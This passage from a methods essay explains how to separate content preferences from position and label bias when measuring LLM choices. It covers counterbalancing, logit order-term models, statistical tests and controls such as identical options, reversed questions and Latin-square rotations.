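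Models also don't always reason when allowed to. Even at the highest effort setting, Opus reasoned before only 127 of its 720 answers, and on nine of the 18 dilemmas it never did. Sonnet reasoned before 598 of 720. In a later session, Opus reasoned before 562 of 720 answers when the prompt was in English, but only 150 of 717 when it was in Korean.

To test the client's influence more directly, the researchers added a typical agent-style system prompt to the direct interface and changed nothing else. The pooled shares moved by an average of 0.17 for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet, so a system prompt alone can change the measured values. But the prompt didn't move Opus towards the answers it had given through Anthropic's client, which leaves the client's influence unexplained.

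The original comparison used a different client for each provider's models, so it is partly a comparison between clients. Switching GPT-5.5 from its original client to direct access moved its shares by only 0.008 on average. A third client moved them by about 0.25 and reversed the model's choice on three dilemmas. A study that names a model but not how it was accessed omits a detail that can matter as much as the choice of model.

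### Refusals that became answers

Through direct access, Opus refused to choose in 74 of 720 draws. It objected that answering with one letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation, or that it wasn't entitled to decide. Through Anthropic's client it never refused. The added system prompt also eliminated refusals, from 85 of 720 to none. Instructions that the experimenter never sees can therefore affect whether a model answers a forced-choice question.

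A program that reads the replies can also miscount refusals as choices. Won and colleagues first used a parser that, if it found no clear answer, looked for an A or a B anywhere in the text. In many draws on one dilemma, about hedonism and discipline, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused with sentences such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The parser counted a letter from each of these refusals as Haiku's choice, which made it look as if the order of the options had decided the answer.

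The researchers then accepted only replies that began with A or B, and recalculated everything. This removed 40 of Haiku's draws, 26 of them on that dilemma, which no longer looked decided by order. A different dilemma now did, so the total stayed at one. Haiku's index rose only from 0.73 to 0.77. A separate parsing fault had distorted Gemini 2.5 Flash's index much more, and a clean rerun raised it from 0.11 to 0.80. The researchers could find these errors because they had saved every reply in full. Even the stricter kind of rule can misread a reply, because a refusal that starts with "As an AI" also begins with the letter A.

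Throwing out refusals can undo the counterbalancing. Suppose a model always picks "A" when it answers. It answers all 20 times when the poem is A, but refuses 15 of 20 times when the surnames are A. The poem then gets 20 of the 25 answers, a pooled share of 80%. Calculating the poem's share within each order first gives 100% and 0%, which average to the correct 50%. Experimenters should therefore give the two orders equal weight and report the number of refusals in each.

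### Does reasoning reveal a preference or form one?

When a model stops choosing by position once it reasons, there are two possible explanations. It may have had a preference all along that reasoning made strong enough to outweigh position. Or it may have had no preference until it wrote an argument for one side, which then determined its answer. Won and colleagues don't choose between these explanations. They say the reading with reasoning isn't the model's "true" value and shows only that the earlier reading was invalid.

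Their figures give some reason to doubt that reasoning simply uncovers firm preferences. When they allowed Sonnet to reason, the number of dilemmas decided by order fell from five to three, but its index also fell, from 0.79 to 0.67, so some of its choices had become less one-sided. This could happen if the model argues for different sides in different runs, or if reasoning merely weakens a leaning. The lower index doesn't show which explanation is right.

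Research on people gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously. Brucks and Toubia cite an experiment in which asking people for reasons led them to pick options whose merits are easy to put into words, such as a humorous poster instead of an abstract one, even when they liked these less. Such a choice depends on the content, but differs from what the person would otherwise prefer. In Brucks and Toubia's own experiment, asking GPT-4 to justify its answer reduced how often it chose the first option from 68% to 58%. The same request strengthened the older GPT-3's tendency to choose the first option.

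*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models write a long chain of reasoning first, they perform almost equally well wherever the relevant information appears. This supports the view that reasoning weakens order effects, but the tasks had right answers. A dilemma between loyalty and fairness may have no right answer for a model to work out, so the result doesn't show that reasoning reveals a preference.

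Won and colleagues gave a later model, Claude Opus 5, the dilemmas in English at five effort settings. The share of answers with reasoning rose from zero to 22%, while the index stayed between 0.93 and 0.96 and at most one dilemma was order-decided. The model seemed to follow the content even without reasoning, so reasoning isn't necessary for that. We can't tell from this test whether reasoning removes a position bias, because this model had almost none.

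A better test would start with the dilemmas where option order decides the model's choice when it answers without reasoning, and estimate which option the model slightly favours after correcting for position. If reasoning reveals an existing preference, the model should usually choose the favoured option when it reasons, and repeated runs should agree. If reasoning forms the preference, the model's choices should have little to do with the earlier leaning. The test would still need to show both orders, since a model might begin its argument with whichever option it read first.

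### Letter or slot?

Won and colleagues call the habit they found a position lock, but they recorded the letter chosen. They swapped the letters between the two options but don't say whether A was always listed first. If it was, as in most tests of this kind, the experiment can't separate label bias from position bias. No other part of the study varies letter and position separately.

If the options instead stayed in place while only the letters changed, the problem would be worse, because a model that always chose the first slot would choose the same option every time and get an index of 1. The study's comparison with an examiner who swaps the order of the options suggests that the options did change places, as is usual. Opus 5 also committed to different sides in different dilemmas, which a simple first-slot habit wouldn't produce if the designated side always came first. But a printed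 copy of the prompt would have shown which layout the study used.

The right fix depends on whether the bias comes from the label or the slot. When Brucks and Toubia replaced letters with symbols, GPT-4's choices of the first option rose from 54% to 73%. A researcher who removed the letters to fix a label bias would have made the position bias worse. The main source of bias can also differ between newer and older models. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), models tried to answer legal exam questions from the options alone, and their bias came mainly from the slot and secondarily from the label. Showing both orders with the letters fixed to the slots cancels both biases if they are constant.

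### What to report beside the average

Won and colleagues propose five steps for anyone who uses a concentration index:

1. Show every item in both orders.
2. For each item, check whether the most frequent letter is the same in both.
3. Report the share of such items beside the index, never in place of it.
4. Don't interpret a low index until the results rule out position bias to a tolerance set in advance. This means comparing the share and its margin of error with the chance floor, since failing to find a bias doesn't prove that there is none.
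5. If the share is substantial, also report the index for the remaining items.

Opus's 0.62 describes only the seven dilemmas in which the model followed the content. Dilemmas selected this way will naturally show firmer choices than a typical one, so the figure can't represent Opus's values on all 18.

A single score for position bias can conceal just as much. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove that, with balanced orders, a common score of this kind is the product of two quantities. For two options and one answer per order, the result is

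$$|F - 0.5| = q \times |G - 0.5|$$

where $F$ is the share of all answers that go to the first slot, $q$ is the share of pairs that are order-decided, and $G$ is the share of those pairs in which the first slot wins. Suppose a model chooses the first slot 60% of the time. Order may have decided every pair, with the first slot winning 60% of them. Or order may have decided only 20% of the pairs, with the first slot winning them all. The score is 0.1 either way, but in one case the model's choices say nothing about the options, and in the other most of them do.

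Ok and colleagues also tested a way of combining orders on multiple-choice exams, using 41 versions of open models. It multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order, then picks the option with the largest product. This removed about a third of the cases in which a model's answer changed with the order, but in some of them the method chose the same wrong option each time. With only two options, the method must give the same answer whichever order comes first, so it removes every such case. Wrong choices can be found on an exam because it has an answer key, which a preference test lacks. In a preference test, if a model slightly preferred one option's content, that option would win whichever order came first, and the final answer would not show that order had decided the original choices.

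Scoring disagreements as zero causes a similar loss. *STONIC* (2026), which profiles models' values, gives a comparison zero when the model picks different options in the two orders, and includes that zero in the average. Suppose a consistent choice counts as 1 or −1. An average of 0.5 could then mean that the model consistently chose one option in half of the comparisons and changed its choice with the order in the rest. It could also mean that order never mattered, and that the model chose one option three times as often as the other. The study reports position effects separately, and found them in all 18 model set-ups that qualified for the test. Ten leaned towards A and eight away from it, so the median effect was only 0.02, although the effects ranged from −0.11 to 0.16.

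Some conclusions survive counterbalancing even when order decides many items. A model that always gives the same letter has a pooled share of one half, so it can't appear to take the opposite side from another model. Won and colleagues therefore counted a disagreement only when two models stood on opposite sides and each had a pooled share at least 0.1 away from one half. They found 136 disagreements across the 36 pairs of models, and 113 with a stricter margin of 0.16. GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 disagreed on ten of the 18 dilemmas at the 0.1 margin. The choice of client probably doesn't explain this, since GPT-5.5 gave nearly the same answers through direct access, the route used for Grok-3.

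These disagreements still concern a small set of questions. The researchers wrote the 18 dilemmas themselves, without testing whether they measure the values they are named after. When they translated the dilemmas into English, GPT-5.5 changed sides on five and Grok-3 on three.

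## How are the effects of content and order estimated separately?

Suppose an experimenter asks a model to choose between X and Y twice, once in each order, and notes the winner each time. Only four results are possible:

| Winner when X is first | Winner when Y is first | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | X wins both | A content lead for X that outweighs any order effect |
| Y | Y | Y wins both | A content lead for Y that outweighs any order effect |
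| X | Y | The first slot wins both | A pull towards the first slot that outweighs any content lead |
| Y | X | The second slot wins both | A pull towards the second slot that outweighs any content lead |

These readings are fairly reliable at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, a single round is weak evidence, because a model choosing each answer at random would match each row a quarter of the time. The experimenter then has to repeat the round and count how often each result occurs.

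Suppose X wins 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. In 100 rounds, each run in both orders, we'd expect X to win both times in 27 rounds, Y to win both times in 7, the first slot to win both times in 63, and the second slot to win both times in 3. Dropping the 66 rounds in which the same slot won twice makes the preference for X look stronger, because X wins 79% of the remaining 34 rounds but only 60% of all the answers. Readers also never learn that two thirds of the data was discarded.

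The two slot counts also need to be reported separately, because they can cancel out in a single figure for the overall lean. In a Spotify study, *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) had three unnamed models compare pairs of answers or documents up to 12 times in each order. They call a model repetition-consistent on a pair in a given order if it makes the same choice every time, and permutation-consistent if it always chooses the same item in both orders. On one set of 839 pairs, a model was permutation-consistent on 37%, leaned towards the first slot on 30% and leaned towards the second on 33%. Its overall lean was close to zero, even though order affected its choices on most of the pairs.

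### Adding an order term

Neither 79% nor 60% estimates how often the model would choose X if order had no effect. For that we need a formula with separate terms for content and order:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(X) = \begin{cases} d + b & \text{if X is first} \\ d - b & \text{if X is second} \end{cases}$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. As before, $d$ is the content lead of X, and $b$ is the push towards whichever option is in the first slot. A negative $b$ means a push towards the second slot.

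The log-odds of 90% are 2.20 and those of 30% are −0.85. Half their sum is $d = 0.67$, and half their difference is $b = 1.52$. Setting $b$ to zero and converting $d$ back to a probability gives an estimate of 66%.

The four counts give the same estimates. Half the logarithm of 27/7 is 0.67, the effect of content, and half the logarithm of 63/3 is 1.52, the effect of order. The 79% is inflated because X has to win twice to enter the "made up its mind" group, so its log-odds there are $2d$ instead of $d$.

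When there are more than two options, $d$ becomes the difference between two options' Bradley-Terry scores, and the same $b$ applies to every pair. Davidson and Beaver proposed this extension in 1977. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) applies it to chess, where the order effect is the advantage of playing White. Sports statisticians use the same term to model home advantage, and the software described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) fits it as a standard option.

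Psychologists separate the same two quantities when they study how people compare two stimuli. Signal detection theory describes a person's answers by their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell the stimuli apart, and their bias, which is a tendency to give one answer regardless of the stimuli. A person with good sensitivity can still make many mistakes if they have a strong bias.

### Averaging gets the direction right and the strength wrong

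Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that the gap between 60% and 66% is systematic. With a constant order term, the pooled share still identifies the right winner, but it's too close to one half whenever there is both a content lead and an order effect.

Separating the two effects matters most when researchers compare models. Suppose two models both favor an option's content by 0.67 logits, but one has no order effect and the other has an order effect of 3 logits. Pooled across both orders, the first model chooses that option 66% of the time and the second 53%, so the second seems nearly indifferent although its content preference is just as strong.

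Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, measured this shrinkage in models that judge other models' answers. They give each judge a sensitivity, which is the slope that turns a difference in quality into log-odds. Near equal quality, leaving out the order term multiplies the fitted sensitivity by about

$$1 - D^2$$

where $D$ is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good answers than the second. A judge that picks the first of two such answers 90% of the time has a $D$ of 0.8, so its fitted sensitivity is only 36% of the true value, even if every pair appears in both orders.

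Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on real judgments by estimating the order effects on one set of questions and the sensitivities on another, with and without an order term. Among the 15 judges for which the comparison was possible, the logarithms of the observed and predicted shrinkage had a correlation of 0.99. Adding the order term raised Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity from 0.36 to 0.67. On a different data set, it moved Mixtral-8x7B from second least sensitive of 20 judges to 15th, so someone who left out the term and dropped the three least sensitive judges would have wrongly excluded Mixtral-8x7B.

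An order term can't recover a preference that barely affected the answers. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even after correcting for order.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that the push is the same for every pair, which is often false for language models. In Yin and colleagues' experiments with colours and résumés, for example, the favoured slot changed with the quality of the options. Glickman's chess model has a term that could describe this. He suspected that strong players exploit the White pieces better, so he let the order effect depend on the average strength of the two players:

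$$b_{ij} = b_0 + b_1 \cdot \frac{s_i + s_j}{2}$$

If $b_1$ is positive, coming first could help good options and hurt bad ones. The average strength of a pair doesn't change when the two options swap places, so half the sum of the log-odds in the two orders still gives the right $d$. The only assumption we have to drop is that $b$ is the same for all pairs.

Separating the effects is harder if the push depends on which option comes first. If coming first adds 1 logit to the poem but 0.4 to the surnames, two log-odds can't determine the three unknowns, which are the two pushes and the preference between the options. Adding a third option solves this in principle. The difference between a pair's log-odds in the two orders is the sum of the two options' pushes, so three pairs give three sums, from which we can work out each push. This requires more parameters and makes the estimates less precise.

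Choices at 0% or 100% cause a different problem because their log-odds are infinite. Suppose X wins 20 of 20 times when first and 6 of 20 when second. A common fix is to add half a win to each side, which gives a $d$ of 1.46. Adding a tenth of a win is just as reasonable and gives 2.23. X clearly has a lead, but the data set no upper limit on its size. In a larger study, data from other pairs help, and the problem mostly affects options that win or lose every comparison. Glickman recommends a prior, an assumption that extreme scores are unlikely, which keeps the estimates finite. The size of such a score still depends partly on the prior, so it's safer to report that the option won every comparison.

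### Can one order be enough?

If a pair appears in only one order, its log-odds are $d + b$ and nothing in that pair separates the two. A larger set of pairs can separate them without any swaps, because content leads have to add up. Suppose the experimenter always lists three tasks in the order 1, 2, 3 and finds these log-odds for the task in the first slot:

- 1 against 2: 1.5
- 2 against 3: 1.2
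- 1 against 3: 1.9

If only content affected the choices, task 1's lead over task 3 would be 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7, but the direct comparison gives 1.9. The sum includes the order effect $b$ twice and the direct comparison includes it once, so the difference of 0.8 is $b$. Subtracting $b$ from each measured lead gives content leads of 0.7, 0.4 and 1.1, and the first two add up to the third.

Cai and colleagues' general condition for separating the two effects is that the comparisons form at least one closed loop around which the order effects don't cancel. A design that compares every option only with one reference, always listed first, has no loops, so a bias towards the first slot can't be distinguished from a preference for the reference. The price list for the car has this flaw if the car always comes first.

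The trick also fails for a model that always picks the first slot, because all its log-odds are infinite. It also treats any failure of the scores to add up as an order effect, which is risky because Chawla and colleagues found that a single ranking rarely explains a model's choices. Swapping even a few pairs is a big improvement. Cai and colleagues tested five order-sensitive judges with only 5% of the comparisons swapped. Rankings from a fit without an order term became much worse at predicting human choices, while rankings from a fit with one stayed stable.

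*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) uses an order term to avoid asking every question twice. It estimates the push from the average probability the model gives the first option. As an estimate of $b$, this is too low if many choices are easy. For example, if the push is 1 logit and content favors the first option by 3 logits in half the questions and the second by 3 logits in the other half, the first option averages only 55%, which would suggest a push of 0.2 logits.

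### The order term in the portfolio study

Buchanan and Foster could read the logits of their seven open models directly, so they didn't need repeated answers. They modelled the gap between the logits of A and B as

$$\Delta u = \alpha + \kappa\,(\Delta\mu - \beta\,\Delta R)$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in expected return between the two portfolios, in percentage points, and $\Delta R$ is the difference in risk, measured as the squared standard deviation plus the squared return. The model's risk aversion is $\beta$, and $\kappa$ converts points of risk-adjusted return into logits. The order term $\alpha$ corresponds to $b$.

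The raw size of $\alpha$ is misleading by itself, because the models differ greatly in how strongly content moves their logits. Dividing $\alpha$ by $\kappa$ shows how many points of risk-adjusted return the first slot is worth:

| Model | Order term (logits) | Logits per point of return | First slot's worth (points) | Order-decided risk-return pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.38 | 0.63 | 2.2 | 16% |
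| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.25 | 2.9 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 3.6 | 15% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.10 | 3.9 | 9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.04 | 4.5 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.57 | 1.48 | −0.4 | 4% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest order term in logits but the largest in points of return, with the first slot worth about 4.5 points. Gemma 4 31B's order term is more than three times as large in logits but is worth less than half a point of return.

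The last column covers pairs in which one portfolio offered a higher return at a higher risk. Order decided fewer of these than of the pairs with equal utility, where the content leads were smallest. The last two columns match only loosely, partly because the order term isn't constant. For example, Qwen 3 14B's bias towards the first slot weakened as the average risk of the two portfolios rose.

Buchanan and Foster also had four of the models explain their reasoning before choosing. The order term grew in all four, from 0.17 to 2.63 logits in Llama 3.1 8B, and changed direction in Qwen 3 8B. Content also moved the logits more, so some of the growth reflects a larger scale, but the order term grew faster than the effect of content. Being in the first slot went from being worth 4.5 points to 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 2.9 to 8 in Gemma 2 9B. These results contrast with the studies in which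 reasoning reduced order effects, although these models are small and the study doesn't report how many choices order decided after reasoning.

### Testing for an effect

The same answers can be strong evidence of an order effect but weak evidence of a preference. Suppose X wins 18 of 20 times when shown first and 6 of 20 when shown second, the same rates as in the worked example. If order had no effect, X should win about equally often in both positions. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven, gives a p-value of about 0.0002, so the order effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

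To test for a content effect, the experimenter can compare how often X and Y win from the same slot. In the first slot, X won 18 of 20 times and Y won 14 of 20 times. If content had no effect, these counts should be about equal. The estimate favors X, but the p-value is 0.24, so 40 answers aren't enough to rule out indifference. For an 80% chance of detecting a preference of this size, the experimenter would need about 62 answers in each order.

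With many pairs and one round of each, experimenters usually use McNemar's test, which compares the number of pairs on which the first slot won both times with the number on which the second slot did. If the counts are 30 and 12, the p-value is about 0.008. But the test detects only an overall preference for one slot. In the Spotify example, the model favoured the first slot on about 254 pairs and the second on about 274, so the p-value is about 0.4 even though the model was consistent on little more than a third of its pairs. To detect order effects that cancel out across pairs, the experimenter can subtract the changes on identical repeats from the changes after a swap, as Lukassen and colleagues did.

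These tests treat the answers, or the pairs, as independent. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical methods, calls this assumption unrealistic. Anything in the poem's wording that raises its appeal does so in every pair that includes the poem. Liu and colleagues simulated judgments that shared prompts. When they calculated 95% confidence intervals as if the judgments were independent, the intervals contained the true value only about 83% of the time. Treating all the judgments of a prompt as one cluster raised this to about 95%. In a preference test, the experimenter can do the same by resampling whole pairs, or whole options with all their pairs, instead of single answers.

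### Repeats, orders or new pairs?

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, point out that more comparisons under a biased protocol only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. In the data they analysed, one model's answers appeared second far more often than first, while another's appeared first far more often than second. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way would not correct this imbalance.

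Repeats of one pair have a similar limit. Suppose we want the average order term across all pairs of a certain kind, and the term varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of $v$. If we test $n$ pairs in both orders with $T$ answers in total, and most choices are fairly close, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{v^2}{n} + \frac{4}{T}}$$

Repeating questions about the same pairs increases the number of answers, $T$, but not the number of pairs, $n$. With 2,000 answers and a $v$ of 1 logit, asking about 1,000 pairs once in each order gives a standard error of 0.05, while asking about 50 pairs 20 times in each order gives 0.15.

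Repeats are worthwhile when the question is about a particular pair, such as whether the model really prefers the poem to the surnames. They are most informative for close pairs, because the information in one answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is about five times larger at 50% than at 95%. Buchanan and Foster therefore describe a design in which a broad first wave finds roughly where the model is indifferent and a second wave concentrates repeats there. (In their own tests of commercial models, they repeated each of the main pairs equally often to keep the models comparable.) The second wave would overstate how often order decides a typical choice, so that frequency should be estimated from the first.

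Vardasbi and colleagues reduce the number of model calls by stopping once one item leads. Their method asks about a pair once in each order and accepts the winner if the two answers agree. Otherwise, it continues in rounds of two until one item leads or the total reaches 24. It needed 3 to 9 calls per pair on average, 81% fewer than always making 24, and was just as accurate. A variant that also used the models' stated confidence made 87% fewer calls but was slightly less accurate.

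The method works because the models nearly always gave a constant answer in at least one order. In that order, $d$ and $b$ favor the same answer. In the other, they favor opposite answers, so the only uncertainty is whether the second order ever produces a different answer. But the method is for picking winners, and it hardly ever reports a tie for a model with no preference. If a model chose each answer by a fair coin toss, the method would pick a winner after two answers on half the pairs, and within 24 answers on all but 1 in 4,096. The final shares are also unreliable measures of strength, because the method stops as soon as one item is ahead.

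A preference study limited to 4,000 answers could use half of them to test 1,000 pairs once in each order, then fit the scores and the order term to those answers. It could use the other half to test 100 of the pairs ten more times in each order. Fifty of these pairs, chosen at random, would show how much the answers vary when the order stays the same. The other 50, chosen because their two options have the closest scores, would show whether the order effect hides a weak preference.

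## Which further controls tell a preference from an answering habit?

When the model picks the poem over the surnames in both orders, a constant bias towards one slot can't explain the result. But the model may still have chosen by label, named the more familiar phrase, or picked an option only because the question required a choice. Each control below changes something that should affect a model that chooses by content but not one that picks the first slot, or the reverse.

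### Identical options

The simplest control is to offer the same task as both option A and option B, as Buchanan and Foster did with identical portfolios. Any consistent bias towards one option must then come from its position or its label. Labelling the first option B in half of the prompts separates the two, because a bias towards the letter A will then follow the letter to the second position.

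Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, ran this test on seven models acting as shopping assistants. They showed each model two identical products at the same price and asked which one to recommend. All seven almost always recommended the first.

A model that favors certain positions when the options are identical can also do so when the options differ. *Maya a1* examines Laya, a small model that scores a list of options without generating text. Laya's developers had noted that its logits for five identical options differed by as much as 3.59, which at temperature 1 makes the best-placed option 36 times as likely as the worst-placed. On 951 ordinary classification questions, reordering the options changed Laya's answer 25.8% of the time. The researchers then retrained it with a layout that gives every option the same position signal and stops the options from influencing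 each other early on. The rate fell to 0.5%, whereas training on the same questions in the usual layout with shuffled options gave 7.2%. In this model, at least, the way the network encodes position causes most of the order effect.

The null test doesn't show how much a position bias matters once the options differ. The seven shopping models looked equally biased on identical products, but a small price difference overcame the bias in some, while a huge one barely changed the choices of others.

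### A plainly worse option

Now suppose one of the two identical products costs 10% more. The reader never recommends it, and the first-slot picker recommends it half the time, whenever it comes first. The table shows what the models did. The last column gives the extra price at which the first product stops winning most of the time:

| Model | Chose the dearer product at +10% | At +80% | Extra price the first slot can offset |
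|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 18% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 21% | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | 44% | Over 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 42% | Over 80% |

A model that fails an attention test may still be reading the options. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, hardly reacted to price, but when Buecheler and colleagues added "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" to one of two equally priced products, it recommended that product every time, so it was reading the text. An attention test should therefore make the bad option worse in several ways.

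Passing an easy control shows little about how a model handles close choices, so controls of graded difficulty are useful. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built "value ladders", each with seven versions of one statement ordered from least to most desirable. Steps far apart make easy controls and neighbouring steps make hard ones. The researchers kept only 100 of 146 ladders, partly by requiring another model, GPT-5.5, to prefer the higher step at least 95% of the time across all pairs of steps in both orders. This makes the ladders cleaner, but it also means that which step counts as worse depends partly on GPT-5.5's preferences.

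### Random labels

Labeling the options with random letters or codes, drawn anew for each prompt, breaks the link between slot and label that an ordinary swap leaves in place. A model that chooses by content still picks the same option, and one that favors the first slot still picks that slot, but one that favors the letter A no longer favors a fixed slot. Seo used opaque codes this way and found that an image judge was choosing by slot.

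*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reversed the number labels instead of randomising them. The options kept their places, but the first option now had the highest number and the last had the lowest. The preference for early options remained, which rules out a preference for small numbers as the explanation.

Randomising only the order of the options is not enough. *GYROval* cites a finding that 43 models still favoured "A". This could be a bias toward the letter or, if A always came first, toward the first position.

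Removing the labels altogether can strengthen the slot effect. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and found that they put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, but Brucks and Toubia saw a similar shift when they replaced letters with symbols. Random labels show whether a leaning follows the label or the slot, but the experimenter still has to present the options in both orders to cancel it.

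### The reversed question

If the model prefers the poem, it should name the surnames when asked "Which of these would you rather avoid?" A model that always picks the first slot gives the same answer to this question as to the ordinary one. With the poem first, the order-term model gives the log-odds of naming it as $d + b$ for the ordinary question and $-d + b$ for the reversed one. Half the difference is $d$, the content lead. Reversing the question can therefore replace swapping the options, provided the slot's effect, $b$, is the same for both questions.

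Asking which task the model would avoid also detects a habit that swapping the order of the options can't. Suppose a model answers "the poem" because those words are likely after any question about tasks. The poem wins in both orders, just as it would if the model preferred it. But the model will also answer "the poem" when asked which task to avoid.

*GRP* (2025) describes the procedure for models that judge answers. The experimenter replaces "better" with "worse" in the question, inverts the two verdict labels and changes nothing else. The experimenter then presents each pair in both orders and counts a judgment as correct only if it agrees both times with the data set's label for which answer is better.

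When the question is reversed to ask which option is worse, the model may misunderstand it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) prints the reasoning of a model that had to say which is worse, $105 tomorrow or $100 today. The reasoning keeps returning to whether the question is really about the worse option, and repeats "You must choose one option" many times. A model that loses track of the reversal and names the better option will seem to have a habit of naming that option. Trying the reversed question first on pairs where one option is plainly worse will show whether the model can follow it.

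Even a model that understands may not reverse its answers perfectly, because its answers also change when a question is reworded. When Blumer and colleagues asked about baby names, about 28% of comparisons conflicted with the best-fitting ranking under the worst two of their 50 wordings. Neither wording was strange. One asked which name the model would "personally endorse" and the other asked for its "preferred option". So the failure rate after a reversal means little until the experimenter compares it with the failure rate after a paraphrase that keeps the same meaning.

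### Rotations for three or more options

Ten options can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, which is too many to show them all. A Latin square uses only ten orders, arranged so that every option appears in every slot exactly once. If a model always picks the first slot, each option wins 10% of the time across those ten orders.

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) used this design for 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten answers written to reflect the values of ten groups of cultures. Its squares also balanced how often each option came straight after each of the others. A simple rotation of three options (ABC, BCA, CAB) doesn't do this, because B comes straight after A in two of the three orders but A never comes straight after B.

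The 17 models chose the Nordic answer 20.2% of the time on average. Position alone can't produce that in a balanced design, because choosing by position would pull every culture's share towards 10%. The models' true leaning towards the Nordic answer may therefore be somewhat stronger than measured.

Rahman and Salam describe the order effects as negligible, which is too generous. They measured them with Cramér's V, which is 0 if an option's wins are spread evenly over the slots and 1 if they all come from one slot, and treated anything below 0.10 as negligible. Their values ran from 0.051 to 0.088. But if one of ten slots gets a share $p$ of the wins and the others split the rest evenly,

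$$V = \frac{p - 0.1}{0.9}$$

so a slot can collect 19% of the wins, almost twice its fair share, before V reaches 0.10. The Eastern European answer got 15.5% of its wins from the first slot and 6.4% from the eighth, which makes it about 2.4 times as likely to win in first place. The Nordic answer, the most popular, depended least on its slot. These figures also pool all the models, so leanings towards different slots could have cancelled.

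The 36,977 valid choices are just under the 37,094 that 17 models would give by answering 2,182 dilemmas once each, so each model saw each dilemma in only one order. This design protects the overall shares from position bias, but it can't show whether order decided any particular dilemma. Showing that requires rotating the options within each question, as *Maya a1* does.

Full rotation also allows a check described in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*. The tester puts one option in each slot in turn and adds up its win rates. If the content has no influence, the option wins in each slot as often as the model picks that slot, so the rates must add up to 1. With four slots and win rates of 70%, 40%, 30% and 30%, the sum is 1.7, so the content matters even though the first slot has an advantage. A sum of 1 doesn't show whether the content matters, because an option of average appeal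 would also produce it.

Shorter lists reduce the risk of mistaking position bias for a preference. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, the models favoured early options more as the list grew, and their choices depended less on where the right answer was.

### An offered tie

If "Equal" is an allowed answer, a model with no preference doesn't have to pick a slot. When the options are equally good, a model that chooses by content answers "Equal" in both orders, while one that always picks the first slot never does.

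Zarei and colleagues tested this with their four judges of news summaries, the ones that favoured whichever summary stood next to the article. Each judge compared 1,200 pairs in both orders, in each of two layouts. With "Equal" on offer, a pair can end in four ways:

- The same summary wins in both orders.
- The same slot wins in both orders, so the pair is order-decided.
- The judge says "Equal" in one order and names a winner in the other.
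- The judge says "Equal" in both orders.

The second and third outcomes both count as disagreement between the orders. Here is what happened, in percent of pairs:

| Judge and layout | Order-decided, forced choice | Order-decided, "Equal" offered | "Equal" in one order only | Total disagreement, "Equal" offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0 | 24.0 | 13.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 45.9 | 42.1 | 0.8 | 42.8 |
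| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1 | 12.8 | 26.4 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 48.6 | 32.3 | 24.8 | 57.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2 | 14.3 | 24.2 | 38.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article last | 23.7 | 18.1 | 13.3 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2 | 69.8 | 0.1 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 32.7 | 30.8 | 0.0 | 30.8 |

When judges could call a tie, order decided fewer pairs in seven of the eight settings. But total disagreement between the two orders rose in six, because many judges called a tie in one order and not in the other. DeepSeek answered "Equal" for only one pair out of 2,400, but adding the option still made its position bias much worse when the article came first. Like any other change to the prompt, a tie option can shift a model's choices, even if the model almost never uses it.

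A tie in only one order is still informative. Suppose the poem has a content lead of 0.5 logits, the first slot adds 1, and the model answers "Equal" whenever the total lead is below 1. With the poem first, its lead is 1.5 and it wins. With the poem second, the surnames lead by 0.5 and the model answers "Equal". If the first slot always adds the same amount, a true tie in content can't produce this pattern, because either both orders would tie or the same slot would win in both. Under that assumption, the option that wins once and ties once always has the better content. Chance can produce the same pattern, though. When the researchers sent identical prompts again, the two reasoning judges changed 11% to 15% of the verdicts in which they had named a winner both times.

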